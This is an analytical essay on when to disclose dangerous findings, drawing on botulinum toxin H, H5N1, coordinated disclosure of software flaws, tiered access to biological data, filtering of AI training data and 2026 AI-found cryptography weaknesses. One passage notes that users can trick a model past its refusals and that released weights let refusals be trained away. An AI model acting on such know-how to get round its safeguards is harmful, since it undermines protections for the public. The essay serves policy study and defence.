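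If anything, a predictable result gives researchers less excuse for being unprepared, because they can decide before the experiment what to do if the worrying outcome occurs. Lewis and colleagues recommend making such decisions early. They also judge the mousepox finding a large "piece of the puzzle" for a motivated attacker. Since the worst case is a catastrophe that threatens civilization, they think the reasons for disclosing the finding may need to be stronger.

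Two years after the mousepox paper, a group of journal editors, scientists and officials reported in the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) that nearly all of them believed some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, though they could not define it in advance. Selgelid agreed in *A tale of two studies* (2007) that some research should stay unpublished, but argued that scientists are not in a position to know which. Scientists also have difficulty judging whether attackers already know something, because they usually know much less about what attackers have read than about what their colleagues have read.

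### Superintelligent readers

Some people apply the already-known argument to future AI systems. One worry is that a very powerful AI might extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, for example among simulated minds. People who want to prevent this sometimes hesitate to discuss it, in case the discussion gives an AI the idea. The reply is that an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would think of it anyway, and would have read the whole internet. One advocate of open discussion compares this hesitation to a snail's fear of giving humans ideas about slime. The basic idea is also very old, since people have threatened each other with eternal torment for millennia.

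The argument is about as strong as it can be here, because a superintelligence can by definition find the idea. But people and weaker AI systems can read the same page, and some of them might be able to use an idea they would not otherwise have had. The argument also concerns only what an AI knows. If the texts an AI learns from affect what it is inclined to do, discussion could matter even when it contains nothing new to the system.

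The same advocate also argues that such threats would not work on most people, and that anyone willing to make them would find ordinary threats easier and more effective. These points don't depend on what an AI already knows. If they are right, the idea is of little use even to someone who has just learned it.

One critic thought these arguments had some merit but objected to making them in public without first discussing them at length with people who were more worried. The advocate replied that such private discussions had already happened and had produced no convincing counterargument. The critic also pointed out that public debate on these questions may lean towards less caution. To show that an idea is still dangerous, someone often has to explain how an attacker could use it, and the people who are most worried are the least willing to do that.

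## The case for openness: defenders need to know

Supporters of openness argue that even if some attackers learn something from a public discussion, defenders usually learn more. Crawford and colleagues suggested that biosecurity researchers might produce most of the dangerous ideas because there are so many of them. For the same reason, most people who read closely about a biological danger probably want to prevent it.

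### How openness protects people

Defenders cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of. In one of Crawford and colleagues' invented examples, well-meaning researchers avoid discussing a dangerous scenario while attackers develop it into a weapon. How much the silence matters depends on what defenders would have done differently if they had known. A hospital that hears of a new poison can stock the antidote, if there is one. Hearing about one more threat helps less if the best defences are the same for every threat, as Bakerlee and Alexanian think is often true of pandemics.

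Secrecy also exposes well-meaning people to accidents. Suppose a scientist finds that a certain bacterium often escapes from laboratories that seem secure, but doesn't publish the finding. Researchers elsewhere, who haven't been warned, then work with it under lax precautions. Something similar almost happened in the early 1970s, when a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory told other students that her group might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another biologist, Pollack, reminded Berg that this virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the danger before that conversation. Warnings like this are the easiest kind of openness to defend, because careless people can act on them at once and the warnings rarely need to include the details an attacker would want.

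Authorities can't stop dangerous work they don't know about. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement poisoned people in Oregon with salmonella. Investigators found the true source only after one of the movement's leaders publicly asked them to look into a member's laboratory.

Publicity can also force a company to act. If a researcher reports a flaw to a software firm privately, the firm may put off fixing it because its customers don't know they are at risk. If the researcher is going to publish in 90 days regardless, the firm has a strong reason to fix it before then. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023) credits disclosure with helping to build a norm that companies fix flaws promptly. This pressure only works on someone who can fix the flaw.

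Funders and lawmakers have to compare a danger with everything else they could spend money on. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post from within the effective altruism community, gives the example of powered respirators. Buying them for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year, excluding storage. To justify that, advocates would have to explain in detail why ordinary masks might fail, which cautious advocates prefer not to do. They can brief officials in private, but voters and most outside experts would have to take the threat on trust.

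Finally, outside experts may find that a danger is smaller than it seemed, as they did with botulinum toxin H.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. Until 2013 scientists knew of seven types, A to G. That October, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, found in a sample from a sick baby, and named it type H. They wrote that the available antitoxins did not work against it. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before there was an antitoxin.

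Some leading journal editors approved of the redaction. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues praised the decision as responsible, and they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had removed data for security reasons. But they also asked how other scientists would get the data they needed to confirm the work and develop an antidote, and whether the secrecy would ever end.

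Other scientists did not get the bacterial strain for a long time. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Arnon met officials from several agencies in May 2012. Leonard Smith, an army scientist, recalled that everyone from the government wanted the strain to test existing treatments and new vaccines against it. That September, Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, told Arnon that he would give up if he could expect only more letters, even though the toxin might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

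Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for at least part of the sequence, which would have helped laboratories recognize the toxin in patients. Rummel says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Arnon also feared that hackers would steal the sequence, or that someone would demand it under California's public records law, so his team kept it off computer hard drives. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that computers could keep biological data safe, but in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, which discusses the disputed H5N1 bird flu papers, he argues that deleting technical details will not work.

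Other specialists began to doubt that the toxin was new. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that the strain also made type B toxin, and that the effects of the two toxins are extremely hard to separate in mice. He added that a combination of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the Californian team's own tests, which suggested that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F. Johnson had studied the bacterium for 30 years and could see these problems from the published paper, but he could not settle the question without the strain or the sequence.

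He was right. When the CDC finally had the strain, its scientists and Johnson's laboratory found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralized the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife, with blades resembling type F and a handle, the part the immune system recognizes, resembling type A. According to CIDRAP's *Study* (2015), the lead scientist guessed that the Californian team had used an older, less potent antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had already published the sequence in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's early results. The full study appeared online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

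### What the secrecy cost

The Californian team kept the sequence secret because they believed no antitoxin worked, and their secrecy delayed the tests that proved them wrong. If they had been right, the delay would have been worse, because other laboratories would have lost more than two years in which to develop an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have done more good than harm. In their view, uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but it also makes any information that clarifies the hazard very valuable.

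Giving more laboratories access to the data makes it more likely that one will catch a mistake. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding it within a year, independently of the others. A single laboratory will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of eight finds it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Another eight would add only about five percentage points. In practice, laboratories that use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so each would add less. Even so, most of the benefit comes well before everyone has the data.

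The case is therefore stronger evidence for sharing findings with other defenders than for publishing them. NPR reported that one reviewer of the original paper agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but advised the team to wait a year or two and publish everything once countermeasures existed. Paul Keim, who had signed the editorial praising the redaction, later argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially and shared the strain sooner. The California department replied that it rarely found anything like this and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

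The facts were also unusually favourable to openness. An effective antitoxin was already in storage, so testing it was enough to remove most of the worry. Lewis and colleagues add that the worst outcome was probably a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since earlier weapons programmes had struggled to spread toxins widely. The known cases are also a biased sample, because if a scientist withheld a truly dangerous finding and nobody ever misused it, few people would hear about it.

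### Giving reasons for silence

Arnon's team gave a reason in print, but Crawford and colleagues complain that people often say "infohazard" without giving one, even when the information is already public. One co-author wrote in the comments that this had ended several of their discussions about disease, however careful they were, and that many people seemed to understand the "infohazard meme" better than anything about biology. The group also worries that people who find the rules on discussion too strict will move to forums that have none.

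*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes the effect on newcomers. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous and may not be able to explain a judgement without repeating the dangerous part. Junior people therefore defer to them and keep to a few approved topics, which one researcher calls the "gospel". Policymakers also become suspicious of advocates who won't give their full reasons, and a mentor quoted in the post says this has already started a backlash.

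Gregory Lewis, commenting on the post by Crawford and colleagues, disagreed with part of the complaint. He argued that people in biosecurity often stay quiet for reasons other than fear of misuse. He considers the field mature enough that beginners rarely have useful new ideas, and he thinks a clumsy remark about even a safe subject can alienate officials whose support a proposal needs. If he is right, fear of misuse keeps less knowledge from defenders than the complaint suggests. But outsiders then can't tell whether someone is staying quiet to protect the public or a reputation, so they have more reason to ask for an explanation.

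Supporters of restraint can reply that a full explanation is sometimes impossible without revealing the secret, and that the norms of other fields may not suit biology. jefftk asks readers to imagine a world with driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security had never developed as a field. The software is full of holes, the people who wrote it have moved on, and nobody remembers how it works. Encouraging everyone there to look for flaws and publish them would go badly. Biology resembles that world because its weaknesses are so hard to fix. jefftk finds this sad but thinks the caution in biosecurity is about right. However, the imaginary world would stay vulnerable for as long as nobody worked on repairing it.

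People can usually justify withholding information without revealing it. A biologist could say that a result might help a small group make a known toxin, that two named specialists from other institutions had read it and agreed, and that the team would publish once an antitoxin passed its tests, or after two years at most. Readers would not know the result, but they could question the specialists' competence and hold the team to its deadline.

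Organizations can also publish their rules for disclosure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for RAND's own research. Reviewers score probability and impact on a five-point scale, and a five-by-five grid places the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Each category has its own recommendations, such as publishing without some of the methods, and an independent body oversees the process. Outsiders can see which questions the reviewers had to answer, though the scores are still matters of judgement. Vogel (2016), in *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts*, wants intelligence analysts to have more resources and a larger role in evaluating experiments on new disease strains. They might know things about attackers that biologists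 do not.

The toxin H case shows why others need to be able to check the reasons for withholding information. Arnon's team gave a clear reason for withholding the sequence, which would apply until an antitoxin was developed. The decision also seemed to have official backing, because the journal's commentary said that a government committee had reviewed the manuscripts and approved their submission. Korch (2014), writing on behalf of the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied this and said that officials had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. The California department, which had told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision, admitted its mistake to NPR. Readers who had accepted the decision because they thought the government backed it were therefore mistaken.

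### A danger with no quick fix

Openness is hardest to defend when nobody can fix the weakness it exposes. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, MadHatter (2023) argued for an extreme version of openness, and commenters raised this objection.

MadHatter's post starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead. MadHatter infers that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it, and adds that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. On this view, people who keep a secret within a small group make nobody safer and are just seeking an advantage. MadHatter therefore argues that anyone who knows of a supposed hazard, and suspects that somebody else knows it too, has a duty to go through the government and then make it public.

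Most of the argument depends on the premise that a danger becomes manageable when everyone knows about it. MadHatter defended this premise by saying that every dangerous process has a limiting step that governments can control. Another commenter imagined an enormously powerful bomb that anyone could make from essential household goods. MadHatter agreed that such a bomb would be a counterexample if it were possible, and hoped that it was not.

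Steven Byrnes pressed the point with a hypothetical expert who discovers an easy way to make deadly new viruses with widely available equipment. MadHatter said that the expert should tell the CDC and wait for permission to publish, perhaps with a limit on the wait. Byrnes replied that the CDC would say it had worked on pandemic defence for decades, would not finish soon, and had no way to restrict such common equipment, and asked how long the expert should wait then. If the CDC would not discuss the matter seriously, MadHatter would start from 90 days, the standard period in computer security. If it did, MadHatter thought the expert should wait as long as it asked, unless it seemed to be stalling for its own advantage. MadHatter summed this up as "90 days, plus or minus a few decades", while Byrnes's own answer was "infinity".

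A ninety-day disclosure deadline is sensible for software because it gives the company time to write a patch. If no patch is possible, the deadline only sets the date when attackers get the method. MadHatter's distrust of officials would be more persuasive if an agency could exploit the secret, as it could with a software flaw useful for spying. But as Byrnes said, the CDC does not want to release a pandemic.

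MadHatter then argued that the details of risky virus research had been public for decades. Byrnes estimated that a person with high-school biology, $10,000 and six months would have a roughly zero chance of making a vaccine-resistant virus today, and asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that raised the chance to 90%. MadHatter preferred a wand that gave the knowledge to governments, and conceded that the original post might have left out something important. With that answer, MadHatter abandoned the post's claim that a secret known to only a few makes nobody safer.

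Byrnes strongly favoured telling the public what gain-of-function research is (experiments that make a virus spread more easily or do more harm) and why it matters, but he opposed giving millions of people the means to do it at home. Many of the arguments for openness require only what he would allow. A legislator can fund a defence, and a careless researcher can take more care, without detailed instructions. Testing a claim or developing an antitoxin does require the details, but in the toxin H case a few specialist laboratories were enough to do the testing.

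## The case for controlled sharing: who is told what, and when

A neighbour who notices a spare key under a flowerpot can tell the owner privately, rather than post about it online or say nothing. This warns the owner without telling burglars where the key is. Supporters of controlled sharing think many disputes over dangerous information can be resolved in a similar way. In their view, people should ask who needs which details, and how soon, instead of arguing about whether to publish.

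Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors compared with good ones. The danger of a finding depends on who might use it, so they reject a single scale from openness to secrecy, on which no one point would suit every recipient. Their rule favours wide disclosure where it would help defenders far more than attackers, as they think it might have done for botulinum toxin H.

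Official policy has often offered only two options, open publication or secrecy. In 1985 the US government decided that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, with exceptions handled by security classification. A biologist's moderately worrying result may fit neither category.

Bird flu shows why the choice of recipient matters. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had made the H5N1 virus spread between mammals. Publishing the mutations could help someone build such a virus, but withholding them would hamper the people who watch wild bird flu for the same changes. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a choice between two bad actors, the person who might build the virus and nature. Telling only the surveillance laboratories would in principle avoid the dilemma, but they are spread over many countries and the list would be long. It was also late to start one,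 because Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, had already presented the work at a conference in Malta when a US advisory board recommended against publication. The public row then drew attention to the research, and journals published both papers in 2012.

### The range of options

Someone with a hazardous finding can choose among at least eight courses of action, and can combine several of them.

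| Option | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Don't do the work | Defenders lose the knowledge too. | A less careful group does it instead. |
| Do the work and tell nobody | Nobody can check the result or prepare for the danger. | Someone steals it, or a team member talks. |
| Tell only those who can fix the problem | Everyone else stays exposed without knowing it. | The recipients do nothing, or exploit the weakness themselves. |
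| Share it with vetted researchers | Somebody has to vet them, and outsiders without connections lose out. | A recipient leaks it or deceives the people doing the vetting. |
| Publish a warning without the details | Readers have to take the danger on trust. | Readers guess the details, or panic. |
| Publish with parts removed | Other scientists can't fully repeat the work. | Somebody works out the missing parts. |
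| Publish in full after a delay | People outside the circle get no warning in the meantime. | Attackers find it first, or the date arrives before the fix. |
| Publish in full at once | The discoverer gives up all control. | Attackers act before defenders can. |

A discoverer can move down most of this table later but can't move back up, which is a reason to tell few people at first. A cautious discoverer can tell two or three trusted people, ask them who should hear next, and widen the circle until somebody shows that the idea is harmless or finds a way to deal with the danger. Pausing for a few days to do this makes sense even if the danger looks unlikely. If 100 people each release a different idea with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. However, people choose confidants who think as they do, so the first circle may share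 the discoverer's mistakes.

Authors can also publish a result quietly. Lewis and colleagues mention leaving possible misuses unstated, writing in jargon that only professionals follow, and relying on the tacit knowledge that papers rarely convey. They warn that these measures have drawbacks and may stop working as science becomes more accessible. Jargon is a much weaker barrier now that anyone can ask an AI model to explain a paper.

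### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Computer security has the most developed procedure for controlled sharing. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe how it grew out of a dispute over publishing flaws. One side argued that publication shows attackers how to exploit a flaw. The other replied that users need to know about it to protect themselves, and that software companies need pressure to fix it. Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness first and the public after an agreed delay. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, now covers this practice.

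Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the program, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. An embargo begins, during which neither side mentions the flaw in public.
3. The company writes a fix, tests it and sends it to the hospitals.
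4. A deadline, which the researcher set in her first message, limits how long all this can take. Ninety days is common.
5. She publishes the details. Hospitals that ignored the update learn why they need it, and other programmers learn to avoid the mistake.

The deadline exists because the company pays for the fix while its customers suffer most of the harm. Suppose the fix costs $200,000, an attack would cost the company $1 million and its customers $20 million, and the chance of an attack is 10% if the flaw stays secret. The company's expected loss from doing nothing is $100,000, which is less than the cost of the fix, so it has a financial reason to wait even though its customers' expected loss is $2 million. If publication would raise the chance of an attack on the unfixed program to 50%, the company's expected loss rises to $500,000 and fixing the flaw becomes cheaper.

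This works only if the company believes the researcher will publish. If she grants every extension it requests, the company is back to weighing $100,000 against $200,000. But publishing hurts the hospitals, which did nothing wrong, so she also has reason to be flexible with a company that is making an honest effort.

The procedure assumes that the flawed system has an owner, but a cryptocurrency has no single owner. Its users run the software on thousands of computers and must agree on any change. Some coins also belong to people who have lost or forgotten them and will never move them to safety. Babbush and Neven add that a currency's value depends partly on public confidence, so even an unfounded report of a flaw can do damage. To address both problems, they published a mathematical proof that their attack estimates were right, without publishing the attack.

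If nobody can fix a flaw, a deadline serves no purpose, as Byrnes argued against MadHatter. The discoverer can still tell people who might build a partial defence, but the procedure doesn't provide a date on which publication becomes safe.

Controlled sharing works best when nobody yet depends on the flawed system. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was evaluating. The company told HAWK's designers in June, and later released the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew the scheme. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post on a security company's blog, Wetmore (2026) called this good news because the evaluation had worked as intended. Since HAWK was still a candidate, withdrawing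 it fixed the problem completely, and no customer had to install anything.

### Tiered access to biological data

Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders to stop people from buying the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could help someone get past this screening. They took a paper on the problem to a workshop that October. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute it.

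The response resembled coordinated disclosure. Researchers from industry and biosecurity organisations developed better screening software and put it into use. Only afterwards did *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) appear in *Science*, about two years after the discovery that Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft podcast. The paper could therefore describe a repair as well as the weakness. Two years is about eight times the usual ninety days, but many companies had to update their screening, and an early announcement would have told customers with bad intentions that the checks were unreliable.

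Even then, the team withheld some of the material. The public paper describes the kind of problem they found and how they responded. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard, from summaries up to working software. Applicants must give their name, institution and purpose, and biosecurity experts decide whether to grant access and to which tier. Those approved sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The restrictions have no fixed end date, but IBBIS can lift them when the material stops being dangerous. If IBBIS closed, another trusted organisation would take over.

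A committee has less of a conflict of interest than discoverers who control access to their own data, as they did with toxin H. Discoverers have careers to protect, and other laboratories are often their competitors. In a commentary on the toxin H case, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, Paul Keim called it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. When discoverers make the decision, an applicant they reject can't easily tell whether they acted out of caution or rivalry.

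Limited sharing can also provide most of the benefit of openness at a fraction of the risk. In the earlier example, eight laboratories that each had a 30% chance of catching a mistake had a 94% chance between them. Suppose each laboratory also has a 1% chance of leaking the data. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. With 200 laboratories it is about 87%, while the chance of catching the mistake can rise by only another six percentage points. The 1% is invented, and the real risk depends on how recipients store the data and whom they employ. Still, the benefit levels off long before the risk does, which is a reason to keep the list of recipients short.

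The committee can wrongly approve or refuse an applicant. It judges applicants largely by their affiliations and stated purposes, which an insider at a respectable laboratory who plans to misuse the data can supply as easily as an honest colleague. A capable researcher at a little-known university may find it harder to satisfy the committee. Refusing such researchers does more harm when the data are more valuable for defence, but the harm is hard to see because a refused applicant has no results to show.

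### Leaving material out of AI training data

AI companies train their models on enormous collections of text. If these include a hazardous paper, the model may later explain its contents to someone who would never have found or understood the original. A company can reduce this risk by filtering, which means removing hazardous documents before training. Filtering is a kind of controlled sharing because specialists can still read the paper in its journal, while the model's users are less likely to learn its contents from the model.

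The more common safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge, and users can sometimes trick it into answering. If a company releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough skill can train the refusals away. Filtering is meant to leave less knowledge to recover, but defenders lose the same help, since a text about how attackers break into networks also teaches people how to keep them out.

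Filtering can also achieve less than it seems to. In a made-up example, a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90% without filtering and 80% with it. The filtered model would still score 50 points higher than the previous one.

The filter lowered the model's test score from 90% to 80%, doubling its failure rate. Without the filter, the score would have been 60 percentage points higher than the previous model's, so the filter removed only a sixth of the gain. This may be because hacking relies heavily on general programming and problem-solving skills, which a company can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary work. A single score also doesn't show which abilities the model lost. If the 10-point drop came from the most dangerous tasks, the filter did more good than the overall score suggests.

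If the company publishes the model's weights, other people can train it on the missing material. A model with internet access can also look up what it never learned. These limits suggest that filtering suits data hazards better than idea hazards. A genetic sequence that appears in a handful of documents is hard to deduce, and a company can remove those documents from the training data. But a competent programmer, whether a person or a model, can work out many methods of attack from knowing how software works.

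### Two choices about encryption

Within one week at the end of 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of findings about encryption in opposite ways. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so NIST has standardised "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

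On November 30, Anthropic published several lattice results found by its unreleased models, including a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind the NIST standards. The company said there was no real-world risk to today's security (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). It had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their panel released its own judgement when the results were published that day (CIRG, 2026, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*).

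The panel agreed that the attack does not break the standards. It matters because of how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Researchers had believed that the work grows roughly exponentially, like 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice. In the new attack, it grows more like *n* raised to the power log *n*. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but the second expression, using base-2 logarithms, rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures illustrate only the rates of growth. The actual attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, and older attacks still need much less computation. NIST's stronger versions also keep *n* at 256 and add more parts, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly.

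The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics.

The other findings are still secret. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the cryptography. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to speed up the move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies backed the advice.

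NIST (2026) said in a short statement the next day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this confidence seems to refer only to the published lattice work. A reader could easily take it as reassurance about the secret findings too.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

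### Comparing the two choices

Publishing the lattice attack while keeping the other findings secret is easy to defend. Attackers cannot use the lattice attack, and cryptographers need the full mathematics to find out whether a better version would be dangerous. The secret findings concern systems in everyday use. The new standards that fix the problem already exist but take years to install, and most organisations can begin without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. If the methods were published now, attackers would learn much more from them than a hospital's computer department would.

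Delaying the warning would also have done harm. The NSA warned in a press release, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. A software update protects a program once it is installed, but better encryption next year can't protect a message that an adversary copied this year. That is a good reason to release the warning early, separately from the method.

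Even so, the warning revealed more than it stated. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The same day, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared this list with the agency's earlier advice and inferred that one common family of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Nobody has officially confirmed this. If the inference is right, officials could hardly tell defenders what to replace without also telling attackers where to look.

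People who lacked the facts reached very different conclusions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the two main older types of encryption were affected. Experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. Soghoian worries that panicked organisations will rush to replace their encryption and accidentally take important systems offline.

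A further problem is that the NSA, unlike the CDC in Byrnes's example, could use the secret itself, since breaking codes is part of its job. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can say. There is no evidence that it did, and an agency protecting a secret source would be unlikely to publicly advise replacing the old methods, as the NSA did. But a private report to an agency with mixed interests needs more outside checking than one to a company that only wants its product to work.

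Officials have also reportedly sought to limit research itself, as well as the release of results. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on two unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for people doing this work and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman defended the government's authority to decide who sees what. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

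A pause is harder to justify than keeping a particular result secret. It also stops defenders from learning which systems hold up, information CIRG had asked AI companies to share, including what they tried and how much effort they spent. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead it might have protected.

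The arrangement also lacks a public date or condition for release, which is the part of coordinated disclosure that holds everyone accountable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. They could promise to publish the methods a set time after a stated share of the most important services had moved. Slower organisations would object, but they would know how long they had to move.

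## Do attackers learn from public discussion?

Keeping a dangerous idea quiet protects people only if some attacker would have learned from hearing it. An attacker might learn that a method exists, which Kingsley thought most attackers didn't know, or how to carry it out. Researchers have to rely on letters, confessions and the timing of attacks to find out where attackers get their ideas. They can more easily test what people can do with information alone, by giving them the information and watching them try, as researchers have done since the 1960s.

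### Two weapons programmes

In a 1999 email, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda's enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons by repeatedly worrying that they "can be produced simply with easily available materials". The email came from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison had bought in Kabul, and he quoted it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). American officials had voiced such fears. In 1997 the secretary of defence, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small a quantity could threaten a city.

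Lewis and colleagues conclude that American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme. The email supports this well, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of this general kind. In late 1998, when an interviewer asked Osama bin Laden about chemical and nuclear weapons, he answered that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. The officials' fears probably steered an ambition that al-Qaeda already had.

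It is much less clear whether those fears helped al-Qaeda do harm. The group set aside a few thousand dollars, recruited people with scientific training and began work in a laboratory near Kandahar. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the project had been further along than intelligence agencies believed before the invasion of Afghanistan, but it did not lead to an attack. The message al-Zawahiri picked up was also partly wrong, since making such weapons is not simple. Exaggerating how easy a weapon is to make might even waste an attacker's time. Al-Zawahiri seems to have seen the difficulty, because he wrote in the same email that the fastest, safest and cheapest way was to look for a specialist.

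The evidence about Japan is weaker. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues rely on Seth Carus's work on the history of biological weapons for their claim that this ban prompted Japan's programme. In the usual account, the army doctor Shiro Ishii read about the treaty and reasoned that nobody would ban a weapon that did not work. The programme he later led killed thousands of people in China.

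The treaty may well have caught Ishii's attention, but Japan could easily have started a programme without it. The idea was not new, since German agents had used biological sabotage against animals in the First World War. Ishii also lobbied for years before the army gave him much support, and his work expanded only after Japan had occupied Manchuria, where he could experiment on prisoners in secret. He needed arguments to persuade his superiors, and the treaty was a convenient one.

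In both cases the attention came from powerful governments. Someone who hears that the United States fears a weapon learns that it exists and also gets a reason to think it would work. An anonymous post on a discussion site gives much less reason to think so. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence against public alarm by officials than against discussion in general.

### Tylenol and the copycats

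In autumn 1982, someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and put them back on shop shelves around Chicago. Seven people died, and the police never identified the poisoner. Kingsley cited a magazine's claim that hundreds of copycat crimes followed.

The official figures are lower. In the weeks after the deaths, the Food and Drug Administration counted about 270 suspected cases of product tampering but considered only about 36 (13%) genuine. Frightened customers had presumably begun to report odd-looking capsules, so the publicity increased the number of reports as well as the number of crimes. About 36 genuine cases in a few weeks is still a lot for a crime that had attracted little notice before, but the size of the increase is hard to judge because hardly anyone had been looking for tampering before the deaths.

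One later poisoner clearly made use of the Chicago case. In 1986 Stella Nickell, of Washington State, killed her husband with poisoned painkillers and then placed more poisoned bottles in shops, which killed a stranger. She wanted her husband's death to look like the work of a random killer, a plan that made sense only because people remembered the 1982 killings.

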